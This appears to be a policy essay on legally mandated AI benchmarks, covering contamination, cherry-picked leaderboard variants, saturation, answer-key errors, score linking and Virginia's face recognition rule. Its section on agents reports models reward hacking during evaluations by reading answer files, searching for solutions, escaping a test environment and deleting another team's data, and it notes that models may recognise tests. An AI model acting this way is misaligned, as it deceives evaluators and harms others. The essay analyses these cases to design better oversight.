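Developers train models on web pages that often include the questions and answers of public benchmarks, so a model can repeat an answer from memory. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured this effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems, and matched the difficulty as closely as they could. Some models' accuracy was up to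 8% lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models' accuracy fell very little.

Removing a benchmark's exact questions from the training data would not stop a developer from training on very similar material. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such training helps, using data from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained versions of a model on different shares of leaderboard data, keeping the total amount of training the same. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

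LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI model, so the result doesn't carry over to live voting. This is a reasonable defence of the leaderboard, but a legally required test would probably be more like ArenaHard than like live voting.

Such training makes a score misleading when the software has learned the test's templates but does no better on other documents. Branford and Kraft cite suspicions that developers have tailored their models to the coding benchmark SWE-bench in this way. A tester could check for this by adding documents from a source the vendor couldn't have anticipated and publishing a separate score for them.

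### Twenty attempts at one pass mark

Singh and colleagues also found that LMArena let companies test several unreleased variants of a model at once and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that accept images. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs.

To test how much luck could affect a model's score, researchers entered two identical copies of a small multimodal model on the leaderboard under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. With that 38-point lead, the higher-scoring version should win about 55% of the votes against the other.

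LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose which score to publish will choose the highest. The size of the benefit is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it and give two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena says the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports negligible differences among 50 identical submissions and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it.

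LMArena's best argument is that the gain fades as new people vote on the published model. A one-off exam has no such correction. Suppose the law sets a pass mark of 72% on a test of 1,000 questions, and a model's true accuracy is 70%. Its score will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points. The pass mark is 1.38 standard deviations above the model's true accuracy, so the model has about an 8% chance of passing, using a normal approximation.

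If the vendor makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.916 to the 20th power, or about 17%, so at least one passes about 83% of the time. The vendor can then sell the variant that passed, although it is no better than the other 19.

In practice the attempts would not be independent. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong on the same test, so a set of questions that is unlucky for one is probably unlucky for the rest. The table shows how this correlation reduces the effect. A correlation of 0 means the variants' luck is unrelated, and 1 would mean they always get the same score.

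| Correlation between variants' scores | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 8% | 23% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 19% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 15% | 28% |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, making 20 attempts more than triples the chance of an undeserved pass. This calculation assumes all the variants are equally good. If they differ, testing many of them also helps a developer find the best one, as LMArena points out, so part of the gain is real.

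### A version that nobody could buy

Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick, which takes text and images, ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard, but it was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It published more than 2,000 comparisons in which the entry's answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Many models had nearly the same score, so the drop in rank overstates the difference in quality.

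Meta denied training on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported.

A vendor of loan software could do the same thing more quietly by submitting for testing a slow, expensive version that reads every page three times, then selling a faster one that reads each page once.

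### Paying for the exam

OpenAI secretly funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems from Epoch AI, and this gave the company access to the test. Epoch AI later said that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, and that Epoch AI was preparing a separate set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when no other model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better program around the model or a different selection of problems, and OpenAI's original chart also included a lower figure close to 10%, so the gap isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But outsiders couldn't rule out misuse, because they had only OpenAI's word. A regulator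 that adopted a vendor-funded test would be in the same position, even if the vendor did nothing wrong.

### Agents that look for the answers

A model that answers questions one at a time has little opportunity to cheat, but an agent like TD's can open files and run programs, so it may find the answer key or tamper with the scoring during a test. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without the developer intending it.

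In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and checked the record of every run. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. Cheating would have lifted the average model above a pass mark of 40%. Earlier audits of similar tests found far less cheating, with one by NIST finding it in 0.3% of logs, so the amount detected may depend heavily on the audit method.

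The UK government's AI Security Institute has found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers to a cybersecurity test.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios across 11 computer environments, with each variant repeated five times. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

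| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These scenarios imitate ordinary work. In one, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The rates therefore can't be used to correct a model's score on another benchmark. But with differences this large, a test that ignored cheating could rank a dishonest agent above an honest one that was better at the job.

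Instructions also affect how often models cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with six leading models in which agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% of them cheated. Of those that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. A tester who runs several agents should therefore keep each one from seeing the others' work.

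Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently then than they do in use.

### Secret questions

A private test set is the most direct defence against contamination, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. Hugh Zhang and colleagues could measure the inflated maths scores only because their problems were new.

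Test questions are harder to keep secret when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer may store them, as Anthropic would have done with the ARC Prize Foundation's questions. A regulator could require developers to delete the questions, but it would need a way to check that they had.

The main drawback of keeping a test secret is that outsiders can't check it for mistakes. MMLU, a public exam with questions on 57 subjects, was for years one of the most widely quoted benchmarks. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 6.5% of the exam's questions contained errors. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. By contrast, other researchers can't examine Vals AI's private tax certificates to find out whether the remaining errors come from the models or the reference answers.

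Wrong answers matter more when a score has legal force. A vendor that fails by one point would reasonably want to see the questions its model got wrong, and a court might order the regulator to disclose them.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends keeping the test questions secret but publishing the procedures for writing, checking and scoring them. This lets outsiders judge the test without publishing the questions, which would make them less useful. A tester could also release old questions after retiring them, and let outside experts inspect the current ones under a confidentiality agreement. Releasing old questions would reveal errors like those in MMLU, but only after the errors had affected scores.

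### Fewer attempts, longer tests and fresh questions

A vendor can enter the same test repeatedly even if its questions are secret. In 2015, the organisers of ImageNet, an image recognition competition, allowed each team two submissions a week to their test server. They found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make about 200 submissions in roughly six months, and they barred it for a year. Limits on attempts therefore need checks on who is behind each entry, including subsidiaries and resellers.

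Singh and colleagues propose limiting private variants to, for example, three at a time and permanently publishing every score. Arena (formerly LMArena) still lets companies test many variants in private under its April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. It labels the chosen variant's score preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

The equivalent for a pass mark is to retest any product that passes, using fresh questions. In the example, a vendor with 20 independent attempts had an 83% chance of an undeserved pass. A variant that passed by luck has only an 8% chance of passing again, so the vendor's overall chance falls to about 7%. However, the second test also hurts honest vendors. A model with a true accuracy of 74% deserves to pass, but its chance of failing rises from about 7% to 14% when it must pass both tests.

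A longer test reduces both kinds of mistake. With 4,000 questions instead of 1,000, the 70% model has about a 6% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts, and the 74% model fails less than 1% of the time. But the tester has to pay for four times as many questions.

Fresh questions also limit the damage if old ones leak. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that new questions become more expensive to write as models improve, because fewer people can write ones that are difficult for the best models. This matters less for document reading, where a tester can invent new borrowers and photograph new papers, as Yang and colleagues did for FCMBench. But the standard must stay the same. If this year's photographs are blurrier than last year's, a product could fail without having got worse, so the tester would have to run several older products on both sets and adjust the scores.

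### Running the test on the tester's computers

Vendors submit their face recognition software to NIST, which tests it on its own computers using images the vendors don't have. This protects the questions and prevents a vendor from secretly having a person or a better model answer them. It also lets the tester cut off internet access and keep the answer key on a separate machine, which would have stopped many of the cheats Kouremetis found.

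Telling agents not to cheat takes less work than locking down the test, but it is less reliable. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight of the 22 models still got passes by cheating, and four cheated more under the stricter instructions. Agents also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's files. Someone therefore has to read the logs even after the tester has locked everything down, and Kouremetis's study alone produced 1,518 of them.

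Many developers would resist handing over a leading model because anyone who stole its weights (the numbers that training produces) could run a copy. The tester would need expensive hardware and very good security. Isolation also changes any product that relies on outside tools, as TD's agent does. A tester could provide approved copies of a calculator or currency table, but not of every service a bank's software might call.

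### Retesting the product on sale

LMArena tested the publicly released Llama 4 Maverick and measured how far it fell short of Meta's special version. A regulator could make the same check routinely by running part of the test through an ordinary customer account, much as the US road safety agency buys the cars it crash-tests.

Arena now requires a company that wants a model on the leaderboard before its general release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Companies that only test unreleased models anonymously don't have to do this. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has tested the public version. The promise is easy to make, but Arena can enforce it only if someone notices the difference.

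Statistical tests can help check whether a deployed model matches the one that was benchmarked. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and compared the answers with those from the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the 31 gave detectably different answers. A service may have altered the model to save money or just used different settings, and different wording does not necessarily mean more mistakes. A regulator would therefore use such a check to decide which products to test again.

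The burden of retesting falls mainly on companies that update often. If every change to a prompt or model required a full test, vendors would delay improvements, including fixes for known errors. A short retest after each update and a full test each year would be a reasonable compromise, although a vendor could then make several small changes that each stayed within the short retest's limit.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

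Nearly all of this gaming happened on tests that no law required. High scores could bring developers attention and customers, but low scores didn't stop them from selling their models. Under a legal pass mark, a model that scores too low can't be sold. A company whose product can't meet such a standard may cheat, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to run their full emissions controls only during tests.

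The United States tightened its limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases in diesel exhaust, in the 2000s. Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 plea agreement that managers had realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new limits and attract enough customers. Engineers instead wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The emission controls worked properly during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Because the law set a pass mark, an accurate result would have kept the cars off the American market. If the law had required only a published emissions grade, Volkswagen could have sold the same engine with a bad grade.

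Regulators missed the fraud for years because the official test never changed and always took place in a laboratory. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the standard in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

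On-road testing also showed that manufacturers more commonly gamed the test by designing cars to do well under laboratory conditions, much as a developer might train a model on documents that look like the test's. After the scandal, the British government tested several dozen popular diesel models and found no sign that other manufacturers had used software like Volkswagen's, but the newest models emitted on average about six times the laboratory limit on the road. Designing cars this way was largely legal, so the European Union improved the test, and since 2017 it has required new car models to pass on the road as well.

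Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties in 2017, on top of a much larger settlement with car owners and regulators. The risk of such penalties had not deterred the company, perhaps because nobody there expected to be caught. If an undeserved pass is worth $10 million to a vendor and the chance of detection is 10%, a fine has to exceed $100 million before cheating becomes unprofitable. Raising the chance of detection to 50% lowers that threshold to $20 million, so spending money on retesting products can deter cheating as much as larger fines.

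Fines are also easier to justify when a vendor submits one product for testing and sells another, because that vendor has deceived the regulator. If a vendor's training data happened to include a leaked question, the vendor may not know it, and it would be fairer to cancel the score and retest the product on new questions.

For loan software, the nearest equivalent of an on-road test is a check of files that lenders have already processed. If a vendor certifies that its product gets 2% of files wrong, senior reviewers should find about 8 mistakes in a random sample of 400. Finding 20 would be very unlikely if the certified rate were accurate. The same check is harder for street cameras. Staff can count the false alarms in a day's records, but they would have to watch the footage to find incidents the system missed.

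## Whether a required benchmark can be kept current

Even if no vendor games a required test, its scores can become misleading over time. Leading models may all reach the top of the scale (saturation), or some of the reference answers may turn out to be wrong. The job being tested may change, for example when lenders start receiving new kinds of document. A vendor may also update its product after passing, so the score describes a version that is no longer in use.

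### From 8% to 74% in 22 months

Older academic tests saturated quickly. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from under 10% in 2021 to over 90% within three years, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results*. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a much harder replacement. The final version of the test has 2,500 questions, 14% of which require a model to understand a diagram or figure, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

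OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set of Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, at 8%. A year later, Gemini 3 Pro reached 38.3%, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Marc Roth are joint winners of Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

The first and last of these scores aren't directly comparable, because o1 worked without tools and Fable 5.2 had them. The top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is 54.8%. The starting score was also low by design, because the organisers considered a question only if several leading models had failed it. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions met that condition. Even so, the exam went from nearly impossible to mostly solved in under two years.

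The maintainers are already replacing HLE. In September 2026 they released a version of HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected edition in which harder questions replace some of the easy ones. Another replacement, HLE-Diamond, is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, adopted it in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in a single run without tools, so less than a third of the new scale was unused at the start.

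Legislation takes longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules on credit scoring will apply from December 2027. Legislators hurried through an amendment postponing those rules because European standards were late, and even that took about nine months. ISO, the main international standards body, says a new standard usually takes about three years, and it reviews existing standards every five years. A committee that started work in 2021 on a standard naming MATH would have finished at about the time models passed 90% on that benchmark.

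Private testers can update benchmarks faster, but they also delay changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) held back changes to keep its index stable while developers released several major models. In September 2026, eight months after the previous major version, it dropped the science test GPQA Diamond as saturated, and seven weeks later it replaced much of the rest of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists nine tests in use and 14 "legacy" ones. A regulator would have more reason to keep its benchmark stable, because vendors plan products around a legal test.

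### Saturated tests and pass marks

Saturation is mainly a problem for people who want to rank the best products. If most document readers get 98% of pay stub figures right, a bank can't use the test to choose between them, but a pass mark of 95% still excludes a product that gets 85% right. Similarly, the original side-impact crash test could still identify a dangerous car after nearly every new model earned a good grade.

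A test can also look saturated because of its scoring method. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple text and image prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98% right on single attempts. When the researchers gave credit only for consistent success across repeated attempts and closely related prompts, those five averaged 85.8%. Among 12 leading and faster models, consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

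A lender cares about consistency because it processes the same kinds of documents thousands of times. A regulator could therefore keep using a saturated set of questions by scoring it more strictly, which costs less than writing new ones.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question and its reference answer, leading models attempted it eight times, and internal reviewers made the decision. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. One chemistry question used the wrong molecular masses, so its figures were inconsistent.

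Some corrections affected only the written explanation, which doesn't count towards a score, but the researchers' results allow a rough estimate of how many changed a question's wording or answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on the text questions with such changes and by 10 points on all the text questions together. That implies that about 26% of the text questions had changed, and the figures for most of the other models give nearly the same share.

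A model that answered everything correctly could therefore lose up to a quarter of the marks on the original exam. Scale Labs calls such a limit a "noise ceiling", and Fable 5.2's 74.2% may already be close to it. The organisers probably lowered the ceiling by keeping questions that leading models had failed, because a model is nearly always marked wrong on a question whose reference answer is wrong.

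Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes two of the models in the comparison. They list scores for one, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It gained slightly less than average, so there is no sign that the corrections favoured it.

Loan tests with invented borrowers, such as FCMBench, should have fewer errors of this kind because the tester already knows the correct income. A regulator would still need to audit the reference answers before setting a high pass mark. If 6% of them are wrong, a perfect product will fail a pass mark of 95%.

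### When the job changes

A benchmark can become outdated when a model's job changes, and the clearest example is face recognition. In July 2020, NIST tested 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on photographs with digitally added face masks. The most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% with them. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed to match 20 to 50% of masked people. A 2019 score would still have been accurate for unmasked faces, but an airport in 2020 needed to know how well the algorithms matched people wearing masks.

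In lending, the mix of documents can shift gradually. The pay stub reader that gets 98% of figures right on clean scans and 80% on phone photos scores 90.8% if 40% of the test documents are phone photos. If more borrowers download their documents and only 15% still send photos, its accuracy in use rises to 95.3%. The regulator can correct for this without writing new test questions by asking lenders each year what they receive and reweighting the results.

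New kinds of fraud require new test items. A set of forgeries collected before image generators became cheap would contain few AI-made documents, so a product could pass without being able to detect them.

### Criteria for retiring a test

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, argue that somebody should have the job of withdrawing bad tests, since companies have little reason to abandon a benchmark that flatters their models. They list seven grounds. Three are saturation, contamination and too many wrong reference answers. The other four are:

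- **Statistical bias:** one answer is so common that a model can score well by always giving it.
- **Task obsolescence:** the task no longer matters, or models have effectively solved it.
- **Invalidated assumptions:** the test simplifies the work in a way that no longer makes sense.
- **Semantic drift:** the meaning of a task or label has changed.

The procedure San Joaquin and colleagues propose begins with a regular assessment. The developer or a public body then publishes a report explaining the decision, the timetable, the alternatives and how to interpret past scores, and notifies users. Leaked questions or an unbalanced mix of answers may call only for partial retirement, in which the tester repairs the test and gives it a new version number. An obsolete task usually calls for full retirement. Developers can appeal, and the review board would include independent experts.

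They suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a list of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. A public body could also act when a test's creators have run out of money and no longer answer messages. In their partly fictional sample notices for a coding benchmark, users get three to six months to switch.

San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no numerical thresholds and compare their criteria to case law. Omitting thresholds is reasonable for voluntary benchmarks, but a vendor whose product depends on a legally required test would want to know in advance what error rate triggers a revision. They also suggest that regulators could block access to models tested on retired benchmarks. Under a mandate, this could punish vendors for using the benchmark the law required, so the regulator would need a replacement ready before retiring the old one.

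### An equation for declining value

*The Benchmark Ceiling* treats a benchmark as something that wears out and needs upkeep, like a road:

Bₜ₊₁ = [1 − δ(cₜ, zₜ)] × Bₜ + A(Hₜ, Iₜ, aₜ)

In words, next year's validity equals what remains of this year's validity plus whatever the tester restores.

- B is the benchmark's validity, which determines how precisely its scores reflect real quality.
- δ is the share of validity lost in a year. It rises with c, the capability of leading models, and with z, the questions' exposure to leaks and to vendors who train for the test.
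- A is the validity restored. It rises with H, the tester's access to expert question writers, with I, its spending, and with a, its accountability.

For illustration, suppose a benchmark's validity starts at 100, and each year it loses 30% of its current value and maintenance restores 10 points. Validity falls to 80 after one year and 66 after two, and eventually settles at about 33. To keep it at 100, the tester has to restore 30 points every year, or 50 if the annual loss rises to 50%. A legislature that pays for a test once and then provides a small maintenance budget should therefore expect the test's validity to decline.

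The paper does not estimate δ or A for any real benchmark, so a regulator can't use the equation to work out how much to spend. The paper also assumes that a benchmark's purpose is to compare leading models. In its formula for a single question, the question is most useful when its difficulty matches those models' capability, and it becomes less useful as they improve.

The best questions for a pass mark are those that a barely acceptable product gets right about half the time, because they separate acceptable products from unacceptable ones however good the leading models become. As the best models improve, such a test becomes outdated much more slowly than one designed to rank them. It still becomes less useful if its questions leak or the job changes, and the required standard may rise, as it can under the EU AI Act's reference to the "state of the art".

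### Changing the test and keeping the standard

When a regulator replaces a test, it has to work out which score on the new version is as hard to reach as the old pass mark. School examination boards have the same problem each year. The solution, known as linking, is to run the same reference models on both versions. If the models average 80 on the old version and 62 on the new one, a pass mark of 80 becomes about 62.

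If the pass mark is far from the average, the spread of scores matters too:

new pass mark = new average + (new spread ÷ old spread) × (old pass mark − old average)

Subtracting 18 from an old pass mark of 85 gives 67. But if the models' scores are spread twice as widely on the new version, the equivalent pass mark is 62 + 2 × 5, or 72.

Zhai and colleagues ran eight models on the text questions from both the original and corrected versions of Humanity's Last Exam, and reported scores for seven of them.

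| Model | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Average | 31.1% | 40.1% |

The average score rose by 9 points, so a pass mark of 35% on the original benchmark becomes 44% on the corrected version. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 pass in both cases, and the other five models fail. If the regulator corrected the answers but left the pass mark at 35%, six of the seven models would pass.

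A tester with many versions of a benchmark can put them on one scale by using models tested on more than one version. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale to compare models over time.

### When linking fails

Linking works if the new version measures the same skill. The October revision of Artificial Analysis's index added new kinds of task, including scientific research done through a command line. The gap between the leader and the best open-weights model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. Anyone can download an open-weights model, though Kimi's weights had not yet been released. Kimi had the highest score of any model on one command-line test, at 67%, but scored 34% on the new scientific one, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

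If a regulator had linked the two versions using only models like the leader, Kimi could have gone from 5 points above the pass mark to 4 points below it without getting any worse. The reference models therefore need to come from several developers and include both weak and strong products. If the new version is still much harder for some of them than for others, the two versions probably measure different things, and the regulator has to justify a new pass mark from scratch.

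An average can hide such disagreement. When Artificial Analysis cleaned up its knowledge test, models scored 2 points lower on average, but the median drop was only 0.6 points. A few models must have lost much more than the rest, perhaps because they had learned some of the public questions the company removed.

Checking that models come out in the same order isn't enough either. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate how fast quality-adjusted AI prices are falling. Excluding benchmarks that showed signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998) but moved the estimated annual price change by about two thirds of the headline figure. A buyer who only wants a ranking can ignore such a shift, but it matters for a pass mark, which depends on the level of the scores.

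Contaminated reference models also lower the standard. Suppose they average 80 on the old version, including 10 points from memorised questions, and 62 on the new one. Linking then equates 62 with the old pass mark of 80, although it corresponds to a score of only 70 on the old version without memorisation.

Linking is wrong when the new version is harder because the job has become harder. If a regulator had added masked faces to its test in 2020 and lowered the pass mark to match, the same products would have passed even though they failed to recognise far more travellers than before. The regulator should instead have kept the same error limit and accepted that some products would fail.

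The regulator also has to be able to run the same reference models years later. Companies change and withdraw the models they host, so the regulator should choose at least some reference models that it can download and keep.

### Expiry dates and annual retests

A mandate needs two expiry dates, one for the test version and one for each product's pass. If a version stays in use for a year and a pass is valid for a year, a vendor that passes on the version's last day can still rely on that pass when the test is two years old. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to near saturation in about two years.

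An expiry date for the test forces the regulator to decide whether the old version is still good enough. The law must also cover the case where no new version is ready. If products must still pass a test that has expired, no new product can enter the market. A safer default is to let the common test lapse and keep a general duty to evaluate the product for its intended purpose. Vendors that expected to fail the new version would then have a reason to delay it, so the regulator needs its own budget and deadline.

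Annual retesting, which Virginia requires for police face recognition software, mainly catches changes in the product. If neither the product nor the test has changed, any difference in the scores is just noise. An unchanged product should need a full retest only when a new version of the test comes out.

### Which updates need a new test

Small changes to a product's settings can matter as much as a new model. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index at the highest effort setting, at a cost of $10.04 per task, and 35 at the lowest, at $0.98 per task. A vendor that certified its product at the highest setting could later switch to the lowest and cut its model costs by about 90% without changing the model's name.

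The rule should therefore depend on what an update can do to the error rate. One workable division would be:

| Change after passing | Response |
|---|---|
| New or compressed model, or lower effort setting | Full test |
| New use, such as business accounts as well as pay stubs | Full test for that use |
| New prompt, tool or list of incidents | Short retest |
| New decision threshold | Recalculate error rates from stored confidence scores |
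| Urgent security fix | Release at once, short retest within a month |

A short retest works best if the tester runs the old and new versions of the product on the same secret questions. Say an update to a document reader breaks 20 of 500 answers that used to be right and fixes 5 that used to be wrong. If the update made no difference, a result that bad would occur about 0.2% of the time. If the tester had given each version a different set of 500 questions, the same 3-point drop could easily be luck.

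The tester should compare each update with the version that passed the full test, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed. If the limit is a 2-point drop and each update loses 1 point, the tester will catch the decline at the third update.

Medical regulation offers a way to avoid repeated approvals. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results it will accept, and it can then make those changes without a new application. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after sale. A vendor of loan software could commit to releasing a new prompt only if the software's accuracy on the secret questions fell by less than 1 point.

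Many vendors build on a model that another company hosts, and may not know when it changes. Their contracts with that company would have to require notice of changes and continued access to the certified version. If the company shuts that version down, the product needs a new test even though the vendor has changed nothing. Buyers then need enough warning that they don't have to stop work while waiting for the results.

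## What happened where a pass mark became law

Virginia and China have both put pass marks for AI products into official rules. Virginia required police face recognition software to reach a set score on NIST's test. China expects companies that offer generative AI to the public to test the content their models produce and reach set pass rates. Virginia's rule expired in July 2026, after four years in which police recorded almost no use of the technology, and China's standard took effect only in November 2025. Neither case offers much evidence about results, but both show how the wording of a pass mark can help or hurt.

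### Virginia's 98% rule

In July 2021 Virginia banned local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. A year later, legislators lifted the ban for most police agencies (Associated Press, *Virginia lifts ban on police facial recognition technology*, 2022). The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell security products, calls the replacement law the country's most stringent on police use of the technology (*Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean*, 2022).

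The Code of Virginia's *§ 52-4.5. Facial recognition technology* contains the rule for the State Police, and parallel sections covered local and campus forces. The state's purchasing office could approve only software that NIST had evaluated. The algorithm had to achieve at least 98% true positives on "one or more datasets relevant to the application", with "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Vendors had to supply new NIST results every year.

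The same law barred police from citing a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, and from using the software to track an identified person in public in real time. It also made unauthorised searches by operators a misdemeanour. Even if police had used the technology widely, these restrictions would have made it hard to isolate the effect of the pass mark.

### How NIST measures true positives

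NIST runs developers' software on its own private collection of images. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the pair counts as a match if the score reaches a threshold. For a given threshold, NIST (2020) reports how often the software fails to match two photographs of the same person (the false non-match rate) and how often it matches photographs of two different people (the false match rate). The true positive rate is 100% minus the false non-match rate, so software can meet a 98% pass mark while missing up to 2 in every 100 same-person pairs.

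A border gate checks a traveller against a passport by comparing two photographs, which is called one-to-one verification. Police usually need one-to-many identification. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database, such as a collection of mugshots, and returns a list of likely candidates for an officer to review. NIST tests this too, and one of its search tests uses a database of 1.6 million people, according to ROC, a face recognition vendor.

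Virginia's 98% pass mark is lenient for current software, at least with good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors in controlled, cooperative settings at about 1 in 1,000, and Virginia allowed 20 times as many misses. It also reports that error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations. Virginia's law deserves little credit for that progress, because vendors around the world made it on a test that most of them took voluntarily.

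### No limit on false matches

The statute did not specify a false match rate. Loosening the decision threshold raises the true positive rate, so software that declared every pair a match would score 100%. NIST's reporting method partly addresses this problem for one-to-one tests, because it fixes the false match rate first and then measures the missed matches. For two border datasets, for example, ROC quotes its misses at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000. But the law did not require NIST to report results this way.

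The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) set out the state purchasing office's criteria in June 2025. It requires 98% true positives on at least five one-to-one datasets or on three one-to-many datasets, but it doesn't state a false match rate either.

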